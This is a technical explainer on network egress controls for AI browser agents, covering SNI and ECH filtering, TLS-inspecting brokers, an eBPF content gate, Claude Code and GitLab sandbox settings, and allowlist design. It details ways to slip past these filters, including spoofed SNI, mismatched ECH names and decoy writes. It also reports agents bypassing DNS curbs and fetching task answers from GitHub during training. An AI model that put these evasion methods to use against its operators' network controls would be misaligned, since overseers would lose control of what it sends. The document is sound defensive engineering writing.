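By default, the firewall filters domains only for traffic from its own private network. If a company sends traffic from several networks through one firewall, it has to add their address ranges to the `HOME_NET` setting, or the other networks' traffic bypasses the domain filter. The firewall can filter traffic from code the agent runs only if the customer places AgentCore Code Interpreter in the private network.

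AWS supplies a test script that opens two allowed sites and two blocked ones in the browser. The script would catch a missing rule, but it doesn't test whether the filter blocks a program that gives a false host name.

### The client writes the host name

A browser normally copies the SNI from the URL it is opening, but a script can give the portal's name while connecting to the attacker's IP address. The attacker's server ignores the name, and the script skips the usual certificate check. Because the firewall identifies destinations by the stated name and not by the IP address, it finds the portal on its list and lets the connection through. AWS acknowledges this weakness.

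In TLS 1.2, firewalls could check the name against the server's certificate, which crossed the network unencrypted. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate. In the working draft *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations*, Campling, Vixie and colleagues (2026) explain that operators then came to rely on the SNI. Many proxies treat the SNI as provisional and open their own TLS session to the destination to fetch the certificate. This check should expose the script's false name, because the attacker's server can't present a valid certificate for the portal.

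AWS suggests adding a DNS firewall, which can refuse lookups for names outside the list and block attempts to smuggle data out in queries. This would help against the Trail of Bits attack, but a script that already has a numerical address doesn't need a lookup. *Network architecture*, AWS's documentation for a sample agent system, accepts that gap for a "confused agent" that uses domain names, but not for a sophisticated attacker. A script that combines a numerical address with a false SNI would get past both the DNS and SNI filters. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past DNS filtering during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

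AWS addresses the false name with a separate product, Network Firewall Proxy, which it introduced as a preview in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*, the proxy checks the requested name before it looks up the address, as Claude Code's proxy does. The script therefore can't pair the portal's name with the attacker's address.

AWS warns that the proxy's rules don't apply to traffic that the customer merely routes to the network's gateway (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). A company would therefore have to close that route or keep the SNI firewall on it. The proxy's preview version also supports only HTTP/1.1 and may drop HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 traffic, which is a serious limit for a browser.

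The proxy's release status is unclear. AWS still called it a preview in May 2026, and the cloud company Classmethod (2026) reported on 11 June that it wasn't yet generally available. In July, AWS listed an explicit forward proxy without the preview label.

### Encrypted Client Hello can hide the name

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the SNI from anyone on the path. A site that supports it publishes an encryption key through DNS. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) specifies how the browser builds two greetings. The inner greeting contains the real host name, and the browser encrypts it with the published key. The outer greeting contains the encrypted inner greeting and a public name that doesn't identify the site, usually one that belongs to the hosting provider. The provider decrypts the inner greeting and directs the connection to the right site, while a filter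 on the path can read only the provider's address and the public name.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) standard in March 2026. Ullrich (2026) notes in *Encrypted Client Hello* that a companion standard on distributing ECH keys through DNS came out the same week. Firefox and Chrome support ECH, while Safari leaves it off by default.

In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues measured how widely sites and browsers used Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) before the standard was final. Of the 13.4 million domains they scanned, about 1.1 million had ECH in February 2025, and Cloudflare handled 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox clients used ECH on a typical day, but Firefox made only about 180 million real ECH handshakes a day, compared with more than 60 billion that contained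 only a dummy ECH field. Browsers send the dummy field so that a filter can't block every connection with an ECH field without also blocking ordinary traffic.

For a filter with an allowlist, ECH mostly causes failed tasks. If the supplier's portal is on Cloudflare, the firewall reads the public name `cloudflare-ech.com` and blocks the connection because that name isn't on the list. Adding it would also allow connections to other sites that use the same public name, and Hajda and colleagues found that more than a million domains could share it. Cloudflare turns ECH on by default for its free plan, so an attacker could easily set up one of those sites. A filter that blocks only known bad names would allow connections it should block, because ECH encrypts the bad name.

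The company can instead turn ECH off in the agent's browser, which Rescorla and colleagues mention as an option for managed computers. Campling and colleagues suggest having the company's resolver remove the ECH keys from DNS replies, so the browser falls back to an ordinary greeting.

Neither measure restricts a script that supplies its own ECH key. It could name the portal in the unencrypted outer greeting and the attacker's site in the encrypted inner one. The standard allows a provider to reject a mismatched outer name but doesn't require it. If the portal and the attacker's site shared a provider that didn't check, even a broker that looked up the address itself might allow the connection, because the address would be correct for the portal.

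ECH doesn't usually hide every host a page contacts. In July 2025, Hajda and colleagues loaded about 150,000 sites that advertised ECH, and 99.74% of the page loads exposed at least one host name, largely because of third-party material. This exposure weakens privacy, but it doesn't help an egress filter much, because an attacker needs only one hidden connection to take the invoice.

### Encrypted DNS and HTTP/3

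The company's resolver can still read encrypted DNS lookups and enforce the allowlist if the agent uses that resolver. If the browser instead sends its queries to an outside resolver through DNS over HTTPS, they look like ordinary web traffic going to that resolver. A default-deny firewall blocks them unless the outside resolver is on the allowlist.

ECH also depends on encrypted DNS for its privacy, because a plain lookup reveals the name before the greeting hides it.

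HTTP/3 runs over QUIC, which encrypts its opening packets with a key that an observer can derive from the packets themselves. A filter that supports QUIC can therefore recover an ordinary SNI. If the filter doesn't support QUIC, the operator can block the protocol, as Connection Escrow does.

### Decrypting traffic at the broker

A broker can read the encrypted details by terminating TLS, which replaces the single encrypted connection with two. A browser trusts a site's certificate because a certificate authority (CA), an organization the browser already recognizes, has signed it. The company creates its own CA, keeps the signing key at the broker and configures the agent's browser to trust certificates signed with that key. AgentCore Browser supports this by accepting custom root certificates.

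In the invoice task, the broker or firewall would then handle a request as follows:

1. The browser sends its greeting for the portal, and the broker checks the name against the allowlist.

2. The broker connects to the portal and verifies the portal's real certificate.

3. The broker gives the browser a certificate for the portal's name, signed by the company's CA. The browser accepts it.

4. The browser encrypts its request for the broker. The broker decrypts it, applies the rules and encrypts it again for the portal if the rules allow it.

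5. The broker can inspect the portal's reply in the same way before passing it to the browser.

AWS says its firewall similarly used to connect to the destination before checking the SNI, so the outside server could detect an attempt that the firewall later refused. An option called session holding now delays the outside connection until the name passes the check. The firewall also compares the stated name with the site's certificate, which should stop the script that gives the portal's name while connecting to the attacker's server.

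Once the broker has decrypted a request, it can enforce rules on paths and methods, such as one that blocks the portal's message form. AWS (2026) says its firewall can match the full path against website categories when TLS inspection is on.

AWS also suggests searching request bodies for patterns such as passwords and personal data. This can catch an agent that copies a card number into a form, but a script could evade the search by encrypting the data before submitting it. A rule that permits only the few requests the task needs would be harder to evade.

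A broker can still terminate TLS when a site supports ECH, if the browser is set up to allow it. Rescorla and colleagues explain that a broker without ECH support answers the outer ClientHello with a certificate for the provider's public name. If the browser trusts the company's CA for that name, it can retry without ECH. Otherwise the connection may fail.

### What decryption costs

The broker can now read everything the agent sends and receives, including the portal's password and session cookie. If the agent works in the clerk's own browser, the broker can read the clerk's traffic as well. Companies often limit this by decrypting traffic only for certain sites, but they need the host name to select those sites. Campling and colleagues warn that ECH could lead operators to decrypt more traffic because they can no longer select it by name.

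The broker also becomes a valuable target. An attacker who steals the CA's signing key could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the CA. If the broker uses credential substitution, it also holds the agent's real tokens. A separate CA for agents, trusted only inside the agent runtime, would at least stop an attacker from using the stolen key against the clerk's own browser.

Some software won't work with a decrypting broker. AWS's *Pre-requisites* tells customers of its proxy to make each application trust the private certificate authority (CA). A browser can usually do this through a setting, but a script or command-line tool may have its own list of trusted authorities. Programs that accept only a particular certificate for a site will reject the broker's substitute.

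Rules can also fail unnoticed. In March 2026, AWS added a warning that customers who inspect TLS need HTTP/2 rules as well as HTTP rules. If a company blocks the portal's message form with only an HTTP rule, the rule might work in a simple test but fail in the browser, because browsers use HTTP/2 with most sites.

Classmethod estimates that turning on TLS inspection raises the AWS firewall's fixed fees about 2.7 times, and notes that distributing certificates takes work. For one supplier portal, giving the agent a login with limited rights may be cheaper than inspection.

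### Reading data before encryption

Connection Escrow offers a way to inspect requests without adding a CA. A component that Gopalakrishna calls the content gate reads what a program sends just before encryption, inside the program's own TLS library.

1. The agent's software passes a request to the library's write function. A small eBPF program runs at that moment and copies up to 16 KiB of the unencrypted data.

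2. The library encrypts the request and sends it towards the website. The interceptor, which already relays the connection, holds the encrypted data.

3. The interceptor matches the copy to the right connection and passes it to a classifier, a program that scores how likely the request is to be harmful.

4. If the score is acceptable, the interceptor forwards the encrypted data. If not, it resets the connection.

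The interceptor reads the agent's outbound data before the encryption library encrypts it. The encrypted session still runs between the agent and the real website, and the agent checks the site's own certificate. The interceptor never holds a decryption key, and there is no signing key for an attacker to steal. It still reduces privacy, because the data it reads includes passwords and invoices.

Gopalakrishna's first version checked only the first piece of data written on each connection. To show why this fails, he had an agent send a harmless request for `/v1/items`, wait for the reply, and then post a secret resembling a card number to `/transfer` over the same connection. The final version checks every write.

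He ran this attack on three small agents with different TLS runtimes: a Python agent that used a shared copy of the OpenSSL library, a C agent with OpenSSL built into its program file, and a Go agent that used Go's own TLS code. With the first version, the secret reached the server from all three. With the final version, the classifier put the probability of harm at 0.001 for the harmless request and 0.999 for the one with the secret, and the server received only the harmless one. In another test, the gate kept two simultaneous connections separate and stopped the leak on one without interrupting the other.

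These tests used TLS 1.2 on a single machine and a simple placeholder classifier that looked for signs such as sensitive words, card-like numbers and requests that change data. They show that the gate can stop a particular request on an open connection, but not that a classifier could recognize an ordinary invoice addressed to the wrong account on the supplier's portal. Such an invoice contains none of the obvious signs of theft.

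The gate also reads only the first 16 KiB of each write, so it could miss confidential text that follows harmless text in a longer upload. HTTP/2 compresses its headers, so the classifier would need an extra decoder to read the path and method.

Gopalakrishna limits his claim to an honest agent that receives hostile input. In that case, planted text has misled the model, but the agent's software still sends data through the normal TLS library. Hostile code inside the agent runtime can avoid the inspection. If it brings its own TLS library, the gate receives no readable copy and safely blocks the connection. But the code could also send a harmless decoy through the monitored function while sending the real data another way, or change the data after it is copied but before it is encrypted. The connection check from the previous section doesn't have this weakness, because it runs in the kernel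 and doesn't depend on the agent's libraries.

Gopalakrishna didn't test the content gate on a browser, but he expects the same method to work with BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL. Chrome includes BoringSSL in its program file, much like the C agent in the test. But released versions of Chrome normally lack the function names that the gate searches for, so someone would have to find the write function's position by hand. An update could move the function, and the agent would then lose its encrypted connections until someone supplied the new position.

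## Whether the agent's software can change or switch off the control

Gopalakrishna's content gate reads data inside the agent's own software, so it works only while that software behaves as intended. Other controls can depend on the agent in less obvious ways. For example, the agent's account may have permission to write to the allowlist file, or the program that starts a sandbox may continue without one when a component is missing. An administrator can test five specific conditions, whereas the requirement that a control be "outside the agent" is too vague to test.

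### Five conditions of separation

1. The control runs with privileges the agent lacks. In the loopback example, the agent runs as `agent_runner`, the broker runs under a different account, and only an administrator can change the firewall rule. An attempt to stop the broker from the agent's account should fail.

2. The agent can't edit the policy. The policy includes the allowlist and every other file the control reads when it starts, such as the script that launches it. An attempt to write to any of these files from the agent's account should fail.

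3. The agent can't issue its own approvals. It may ask for a new destination, but the answer has to come from a person or program it doesn't control.

4. The control covers every process the agent starts. The administrator should try a forbidden request from the browser, from a script, and from a program that the script starts.

5. Failure blocks traffic. When the administrator stops the broker, the agent should lose its network access.

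A control can meet four of these conditions and still offer little protection, as when a kernel firewall rule covers every process under the agent's account but that account has administrator rights.

Gopalakrishna also wants the control to work without relying on the agent's software. "Anything the agent must opt into, it can opt out of," he writes. By this standard, neither a proxy environment variable nor a security library that the agent has to load is a separate control.

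A browser agent operates windows and buttons much as a person does, so if an approval prompt appears on a desktop the agent controls, the company can't be sure that a person clicked the button. The prompt should appear in the clerk's own session or on another device. Running the agent under a separate account helps, since a program in one user's session normally can't click buttons in another's.

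### The argument for a control plane

Tran and colleagues object to the agent enforcing restrictions on itself. They conclude that critical actions need deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same request, and that whatever applies those rules has to operate independently of the agent.

Tran and colleagues base their model on two earlier designs for company networks, SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007). In SANE, a central server made every access decision, and the switches that forwarded traffic carried them out. Ethane's designers argued that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. Tran and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that a guardrail the agent can ignore doesn't reliably enforce anything.

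Network engineers might object that this puts too much into the network. They could cite the "end-to-end argument", which Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in 1984 and which people often summarize as "keep the network dumb". In the usual example, file transfer, the receiving computer may damage the file while saving it even if the network delivers every packet correctly, so only that computer can check that the file is intact.

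Tran and colleagues reply that the summary leaves out a condition. Under the argument, a function belongs at the endpoints when only they can perform it correctly and completely. For egress control, the endpoint is the agent, which an attacker may be manipulating, so the control belongs outside it.

This is a sound reason not to rely on the agent, but Tran and colleagues go too far when they claim that central control leaves nothing for anyone else to do. They acknowledge that their design cannot control data once an outside service has received it. The supplier still has to limit what the agent's login can do.

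In their design, the company writes its policies in a control plane, a central system that the agents can't reach. The control plane distributes the policies but doesn't rule on individual requests. A sidecar, which is a separate program beside each agent, does that:

1. The sidecar's gateway intercepts an action, such as a request to send the invoice.

2. A classifier passes clear cases to a rule engine. It passes cases that depend on context to a "semantic engine".

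3. The semantic engine considers the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions.

4. The gateway allows, modifies or refuses the action, or refers it to a person, and records the decision.

The semantic engine might detect that the agent is about to send the invoice to a stranger through the portal's message form, but some of the engine's information comes from the agent. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate this information so that the engine authorizes a forbidden action. The agent would then influence its own approval, even though a separate program makes the decision.

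Each agent also declares its role and trust level when it starts, and the control plane derives the agent's permissions from that declaration. An operator should assign these values independently, or at least have another system confirm them.

Tran and colleagues offer the architecture as a reference design and report no measurements, so their work doesn't show how often the semantic engine would make mistakes, how much delay the sidecar would add, or how reliably it would catch traffic from every process. The case for keeping policy out of the agent's reach doesn't depend on those figures, but a company deciding whether to build the system would need them.

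### Claude Code's settings

Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, not a browser, but a sandbox for a browser agent would need similar settings. Anthropic's documentation shows how much the separation depends on those settings.

Even with the sandbox turned on, Claude Code by default runs commands outside it if a required component is missing, such as Bubblewrap on Linux, or if the platform doesn't support it, as with native Windows. If an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` to true, Claude Code exits at startup instead. It then can't start on native Windows at all, so a company with both Windows and other machines has to leave the setting off on Windows or move its Windows users to WSL2.

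This default is easy to overlook because the sandbox behaves differently once it is running. If the proxy crashes then, sandboxed commands should lose network access because they have no other route. The risk of failing open is mainly at startup.

Claude Code may also ask to run a command again without the sandbox if the command fails inside it. Depending on the settings, a person may approve the retry, a separate classifier model may review it, or it may go ahead without a prompt. An administrator who wants a firm boundary can turn retries off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. The three main settings for a company are:

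```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The administrator should deliver them as managed settings, which override the user's own values for these keys.

Sandboxed commands can normally write to the project folder, which may contain settings for Claude Code. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to the files Claude Code loads settings and code from, to shell startup files, and to the scripts that Git runs automatically. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection. Turning off filesystem isolation removes the protection from all of these files, but a project's own settings can't turn isolation off.

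Filesystem isolation matters even to a company that cares only about network traffic. Anthropic warns that, without it, a command could widen its own access by changing files that later commands rely on. Claude Code's built-in editing tools run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, so the administrator has to check those rules too.

Settings can also come from a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code, and a stranger may have written them. When an administrator turns off retries through managed settings, the sandbox becomes "admin-required". Claude Code then ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, such as a list of commands to run outside it, but still accepts extra restrictions. Full protection requires Claude Code 2.1.285 or later. In earlier versions, a project could turn retries back on after a user had turned them off.

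An admin-required sandbox protects the policy from the repository, but not fully from the developer, whose own settings can still exempt commands or add writable folders because most of these options have no administrator lock. The `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting does lock network destinations. When it is on, Claude Code accepts only the administrator's list of domains and refuses other hosts without prompting the user. Only managed settings can then direct the sandbox's traffic to a different proxy.

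In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The agent lists the extra hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. An approval covers only that command, which is narrower than the session-long approval that Gopalakrishna criticized. The agent doesn't approve its own request, but the classifier is also a model and may make mistakes. A company that prefers a fixed rule can set `strictAllowlist`, which refuses every host that isn't on the allowlist and disables these per-command requests.

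### GitLab's runner sandbox

GitLab, the version-control site used in the CELLMATE tests, also offers AI agents. Some of the agents' tasks, which GitLab calls flows, run on runners, the machines that carry out a project's automated jobs. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the service wraps these flows in Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

The sandbox needs the runtime in the job's container image and permission to create certain Linux namespaces. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the flow without the sandbox and prints a warning in the job's log. The network policy then doesn't apply, so the job can contact any destination the runner can reach. The flow can still produce the expected result, so the person who started it has little reason to read the log.

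GitLab 19.6 introduced an option called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on, and a job then fails if it can't start the sandbox. The option applies to every project in the group or installation, and a project can't turn it off in its configuration file.

The option checks for the sandbox runtime from inside the job. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls what is inside the job, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for those projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes network policy. Either would also work for projects with custom images, because both apply outside the job. A company that runs a browser agent in a container should check the sandbox from the host and add a second restriction there.

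GitLab lets administrators decide whether projects may extend the allowlist. In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's allowed domains to the administrator's list. In strict mode, it ignores them, although a project can still block more domains. Strict mode suits the invoice task better because the task's allowlist is short and stable.

GitLab reads a project's part of the policy only from a file on the default branch, the main version of the code. A change that an agent proposes on another branch has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to this file. The review matters because the file can also contain setup commands, which run outside the sandbox with the credentials of whoever starts the flow, according to GitLab's *Security considerations*. Anyone who can change the file can therefore affect other people's runs.

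The sandbox also has its own settings file. An earlier GitLab configuration kept the platform's settings together with the agent's temporary files. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes moving the settings to a separate directory and explicitly denying the agent write access to it. The agent could then use the ordinary temporary folder.

GitLab's default container image runs as root, the Linux administrator account, while a hardened image runs as an ordinary user. Root inside a container doesn't necessarily have full control of the host, but it gives an attacker more privileges than an ordinary user account would.

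Blocking on failure can stop legitimate work. On 3 June 2026, some sandboxed flows couldn't start after a change to the agent's default configuration. According to GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026), the flows needed a WebSocket connection to GitLab, which the sandbox's proxy didn't support. GitLab reversed the change and, in the meantime, suggested installing a particular version of its command-line client. A company that requires a sandbox should have a similar fix ready, because people who can't work will be tempted to turn the sandbox off.

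### A fault with empty allowlists

An empty allowlist should block everything. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox runtime did not properly enforce the network sandbox when the policy contained no allowed domains, because of a bug in its sandboxing logic. Code inside the sandbox could therefore make outside requests. The advisory, dated 4 December 2025, lists version 0.0.16 as the fix.

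A user's post, *allowedDomains*, describes the same fault in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation said an empty list meant no network access, but the user found the sandbox allowed connections to any server. The post says Claude Code 2.0.55 fixed the fault and criticizes the release notes for not identifying the change as a security fix. The advisory supports the account of the fault but doesn't cover the release notes.

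INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the fault a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. But a company that used an empty list of allowed destinations to block all network access would have lost that protection. GitLab's sandbox always allows a few destinations, so the fault, as described, probably didn't affect its normal configuration. GitLab now requires version 0.0.20 or later of the runtime in custom images.

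An administrator might test an allowlist by adding one permitted site and trying to open another. That test would probably have missed this fault, because the list wouldn't have been empty. It is better to start with the default configuration and add to it:

1. Leave the allowlist empty and try to contact a harmless server that the company controls. The request should fail, and the server's log should show no contact.

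2. Add the supplier's portal. The portal should now load, while requests to the test server should still fail.

3. On a test machine, remove a component the sandbox needs. The agent should refuse to start.

4. Repeat these checks after each update to the agent or the sandbox.

Test requests have to come from inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, commands that a person types at the shell prompt usually run outside it, so Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run the test commands. GitLab suggests a test flow that prints its own results. The test server's log provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

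### What each design still has to trust

A control that meets all five conditions still depends on other software and on the people who manage it. The table lists the main dependencies.

| Design | Software the company must trust | People and keys the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in the browser | The kernel, the browser and its extensions | Whoever sets the browser's policies |
| Firewall rules | The kernel and the firewall service | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
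| Broker | The kernel and the broker | The broker's administrator and, if it decrypts traffic, its CA signing key |
| Connection Escrow | The kernel, the interceptor, the verifier and the software that manages the cluster | The cluster's administrators and the keys of the verifier and interceptor |
| Control plane with sidecars | The control plane, the sidecars and any models they use to judge requests | The authors of the policies and any keys that protect permissions from forgery |

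All of these designs depend on the kernel to keep programs apart. Gopalakrishna assumes that an attacker can't escape the container or gain root access on the host machine, and leaves those problems to the sandbox. A serious flaw in the kernel could defeat firewall rules, network namespaces and eBPF programs on the same machine. Installing security updates promptly reduces this risk. A virtual machine gives the agent a separate kernel, and a broker on another computer would still filter traffic if the agent's machine were compromised.

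Signing keys matter most in designs that issue approvals. In Connection Escrow, someone who obtained the verifier's key could forge approvals. The company should keep the verifier's and interceptor's keys out of the agent's pod and replace them if it suspects a leak. Tran and colleagues also want unforgeable permissions, but they don't specify how to store or replace the keys these would probably require.

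An administrator can change any of these controls, so the agent must not have administrator rights. On the clerk's computer, the agent needs its own ordinary account, especially if the clerk is an administrator. In Kubernetes, Connection Escrow covers only the pods that the operator has marked for supervision, so the agent's account should not have permission to change pods or their labels.

A browser agent can also get administrator rights through a website. Companies manage many firewalls, brokers and cloud sandboxes from web pages. GitLab's option to require the sandbox, for example, is a checkbox on such a page. If the agent works in a browser where an administrator has signed in, it may be able to change the policy without any special access to the computer. The company should keep these management sites off the agent's allowlist and give the agent logins that have no rights on those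 sites.

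## How narrow the boundary can be for an agent that must browse

Behind a broker, the invoice task needs only the supplier's portal, the accounts system and the model's endpoint. With only those three entries on the allowlist, it is easy to keep a firewall's management page off it. The agent uses the same hosts every month, so a request for any other host is a reason to investigate.

Now suppose the clerk asks the agent to find a cheaper supplier of packaging. The agent has to search the web and read sites that nobody at the company has heard of, so it can't do the work under default deny. If the company instead allows every host except known bad ones, an attacker can get around the blocklist by registering a new domain.

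Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. That might take an afternoon for the invoice task, but for research the list of allowed sites would change with every search.

### How a three-host list grows

Even the invoice list probably won't stay at three hosts, because most web pages load material from other companies. At least 90% of pages used one or more third parties in the July 2025 data for the 2025 Web Almanac's *Third Parties* chapter. The chapter's 2024 edition gives a median of 27 third parties per page for the top million websites and 66 for the top thousand. The 2025 edition reports a significant fall in the number of third-party domains, so 27 is probably too high now.

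If the portal and the accounts system each loaded material from 27 third parties, the list could grow from three entries to 57. The two sites might share some services, since Google runs most of the ten most common third-party domains, and that would shorten the list. Business systems behind a login may also carry less advertising than public home pages.

But the survey's method leaves some hosts out. It counts each third party once, even one that uses many subdomains, while an allowlist of exact names needs an entry for each subdomain. The crawler also doesn't scroll or click, so it can miss material that a page loads only when the agent opens an invoice.

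A third-party script may also load a script from another company, which then loads an image from yet another. The Web Almanac found a median depth of three for these chains in 2025. The supplier may therefore not know every host its own portal uses, and that list can change even if the supplier changes nothing.

The company doesn't have to allow all of these hosts. Suppose a test run with harmless data shows that the portal loads the following:

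| Material | Likely effect of blocking it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts from the supplier's file server | Buttons may not work | Allow |
| An outside sign-in service | The agent can't log in | Allow |
| Invoice files from a cloud storage host | The download fails | Allow that exact host |
| Fonts | The text looks different | Block |
| Advertising and analytics | Usually none for this task | Block |
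| A support chat window | The chat is missing | Block |

The list grows to six hosts, plus whatever the accounts system needs. Blocking the analytics service is worthwhile even though the portal's use of it is harmless, because the service accepts data for many customers' accounts. An attacker with one of those accounts might be able to receive the invoice through it.

### Ways to add a host during a run

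When the agent needs a host that isn't on the list, a person or program has to decide whether to allow it and for how long.

| Method | How long the host stays open | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for one connection | Until that connection closes | Many prompts |
| Approval for a session | Until the session ends | Covers later uploads to the same host |
| Permanent approval | Until someone removes it | People forget old entries |
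| Host list for one command | While the command runs | The reviewing classifier can make mistakes |
| Reviewed change to a settings file | Until someone changes it back | Too slow for a task in progress |
| Strict list without prompts | No new hosts during the run | The task may stop |

Claude Code offers several of these for sandboxed shell commands. The user can approve a host for the session or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for future sessions. According to Anthropic, that rule normally applies to the current project, but when an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code saves it in the user's own settings, where it applies to every project. Requiring the sandbox may therefore make permanent approvals apply more widely, unless the administrator also locks the list of domains.

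In auto mode, the classifier reviews a command together with its host list, which can contain wildcards and numerical addresses. If the command tries to reach a host that no approved command has listed, Claude Code refuses the connection without asking anyone and tells the agent which host it blocked. The agent can add the host and run the command again, which sends the longer list back to the classifier.

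This suits a command such as a software installation, which ends within minutes. A browser may run for hours, and any hosts approved for the command that started it would stay reachable the whole time. A browser agent would need something closer to a separate list of hosts for each site, which the broker discards when the agent leaves that site. But the agent can't name all the hosts a page uses before loading it. If each attempt revealed only the next script in a chain, the agent might have to reload the page several times.

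GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* uses a reviewed change to a settings file. This method works when a company adopts a new supplier, but not when an agent is halfway through a search. For the invoice task, the company can put the few hosts the agent needs on a strict list before the first real run.

### What people do with approval prompts

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team recommended asking the user to separately approve each connection to an unlisted host, though it also warned that people who see frequent prompts may stop reading them.

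Separate approvals are useful only if prompts are rare. NVIDIA therefore treats manual approval as an infrequent fallback for unanticipated cases. An invoice agent with a good allowlist might trigger one prompt in several months, while a research agent could trigger one with each search result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most of the permission requests were probably safe, so the 97% figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users read a plan more closely than a single command.

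In a controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The prompts were about shell commands, and a clerk might find a strange host name easier or harder to judge. Anthropic published the results to support a change that removes most prompts, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even with these limits, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't count on a person to catch the unknown host.

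If a broker asked about every third party on a page, the clerk would get more than 50 prompts from two pages with 27 third parties each. OpenAI's cloud browser asks by default only when the agent is about to open a new website, which means far fewer prompts. But the clerk would then be judging only the site itself, not the other hosts its pages load content from.

People also avoid prompts by writing exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. According to Anthropic, that mode also lets sandboxed commands reach hosts outside the allowlist unless a strict or managed list is in force, so a user who only wanted fewer interruptions may have lifted the network restrictions too.

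### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic ran the dangerous commands from the test through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). Its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The classifier reviewed commands better than the testers did, but it let 116 dangerous ones through, so it is a poor substitute for a rule that blocks every unlisted host.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, which connected Claude Code and Codex to the same simple set of browser tools and ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the classifier to prevent.

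The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer on. The reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer, and the test left out the protections in both vendors' browser extensions, so the rates may not apply to the newer reviewer or the extensions.

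A classifier is most useful for deciding exceptions within a fixed limit that it cannot override. In Claude Code, for example, a host on the denied list stays blocked even if the classifier approves a command that names it. A company could let a classifier decide which unfamiliar supplier sites an agent may visit during research, while a fixed rule blocks the agent from the accounts system.

### Rules for parts of a site, and rules that change

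A list of hosts is either too broad or too narrow when the agent needs one part of a site and should stay out of another. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning, describes a proxy with finer rules. The proxy supports the company's training of a language model, in which groups of agents attempt tasks in sandboxes. It is not meant for web browsing, but a broker for a browser agent could use the same kinds of rules.

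The agents needed the network to install software and download models, but they also used it to find the answers to their tasks. In one set of programming tasks, the team removed the solutions from the code's stored history. An audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

The team couldn't always turn the network off, so it wrote a policy for each sandbox. A policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and HTTP method. Ready-made rules for common software registries follow, and the proxy denies everything else. For the invoice task, such a policy might read:

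1. Deny the portal's message form.
2. Allow the rest of the portal.
3. Allow the model's endpoint and the accounts system's pages for entering invoices.
4. Deny everything else.

The order of the rules matters if the proxy applies the first one that matches. If the first two rules were reversed, the agent could use the message form. General Reasoning had a similar problem with a public service that distributes Go code. The service also offered later versions of the code the agents were supposed to fix, and other people's copies of it, so the team put rules denying both ahead of the rule allowing the service.

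The proxy checks each request inside the encrypted tunnel, so a company that copied the design would take on the drawbacks of decrypting traffic. When the proxy refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, and the agent's tool fails immediately instead of waiting. The proxy has an audit mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it. An administrator could try the invoice task in this mode and correct the list before enforcing it.

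Rules on paths and methods work only for sites that someone has studied. For the packaging research, allowing GET requests to any host and blocking POST requests would not limit the agent to reading, because a GET request can carry the invoice in a long web address. The attacker's server receives the address whether or not the page exists.

Zarov and colleagues can also change a sandbox's policy during a run. For example, the sandbox may need wide access while it downloads code and installs software. The program that manages the task then switches to a narrower policy before the agent's first command and waits for the proxy to confirm that the new policy is in force. By then, the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including tunnels still waiting for a reply.

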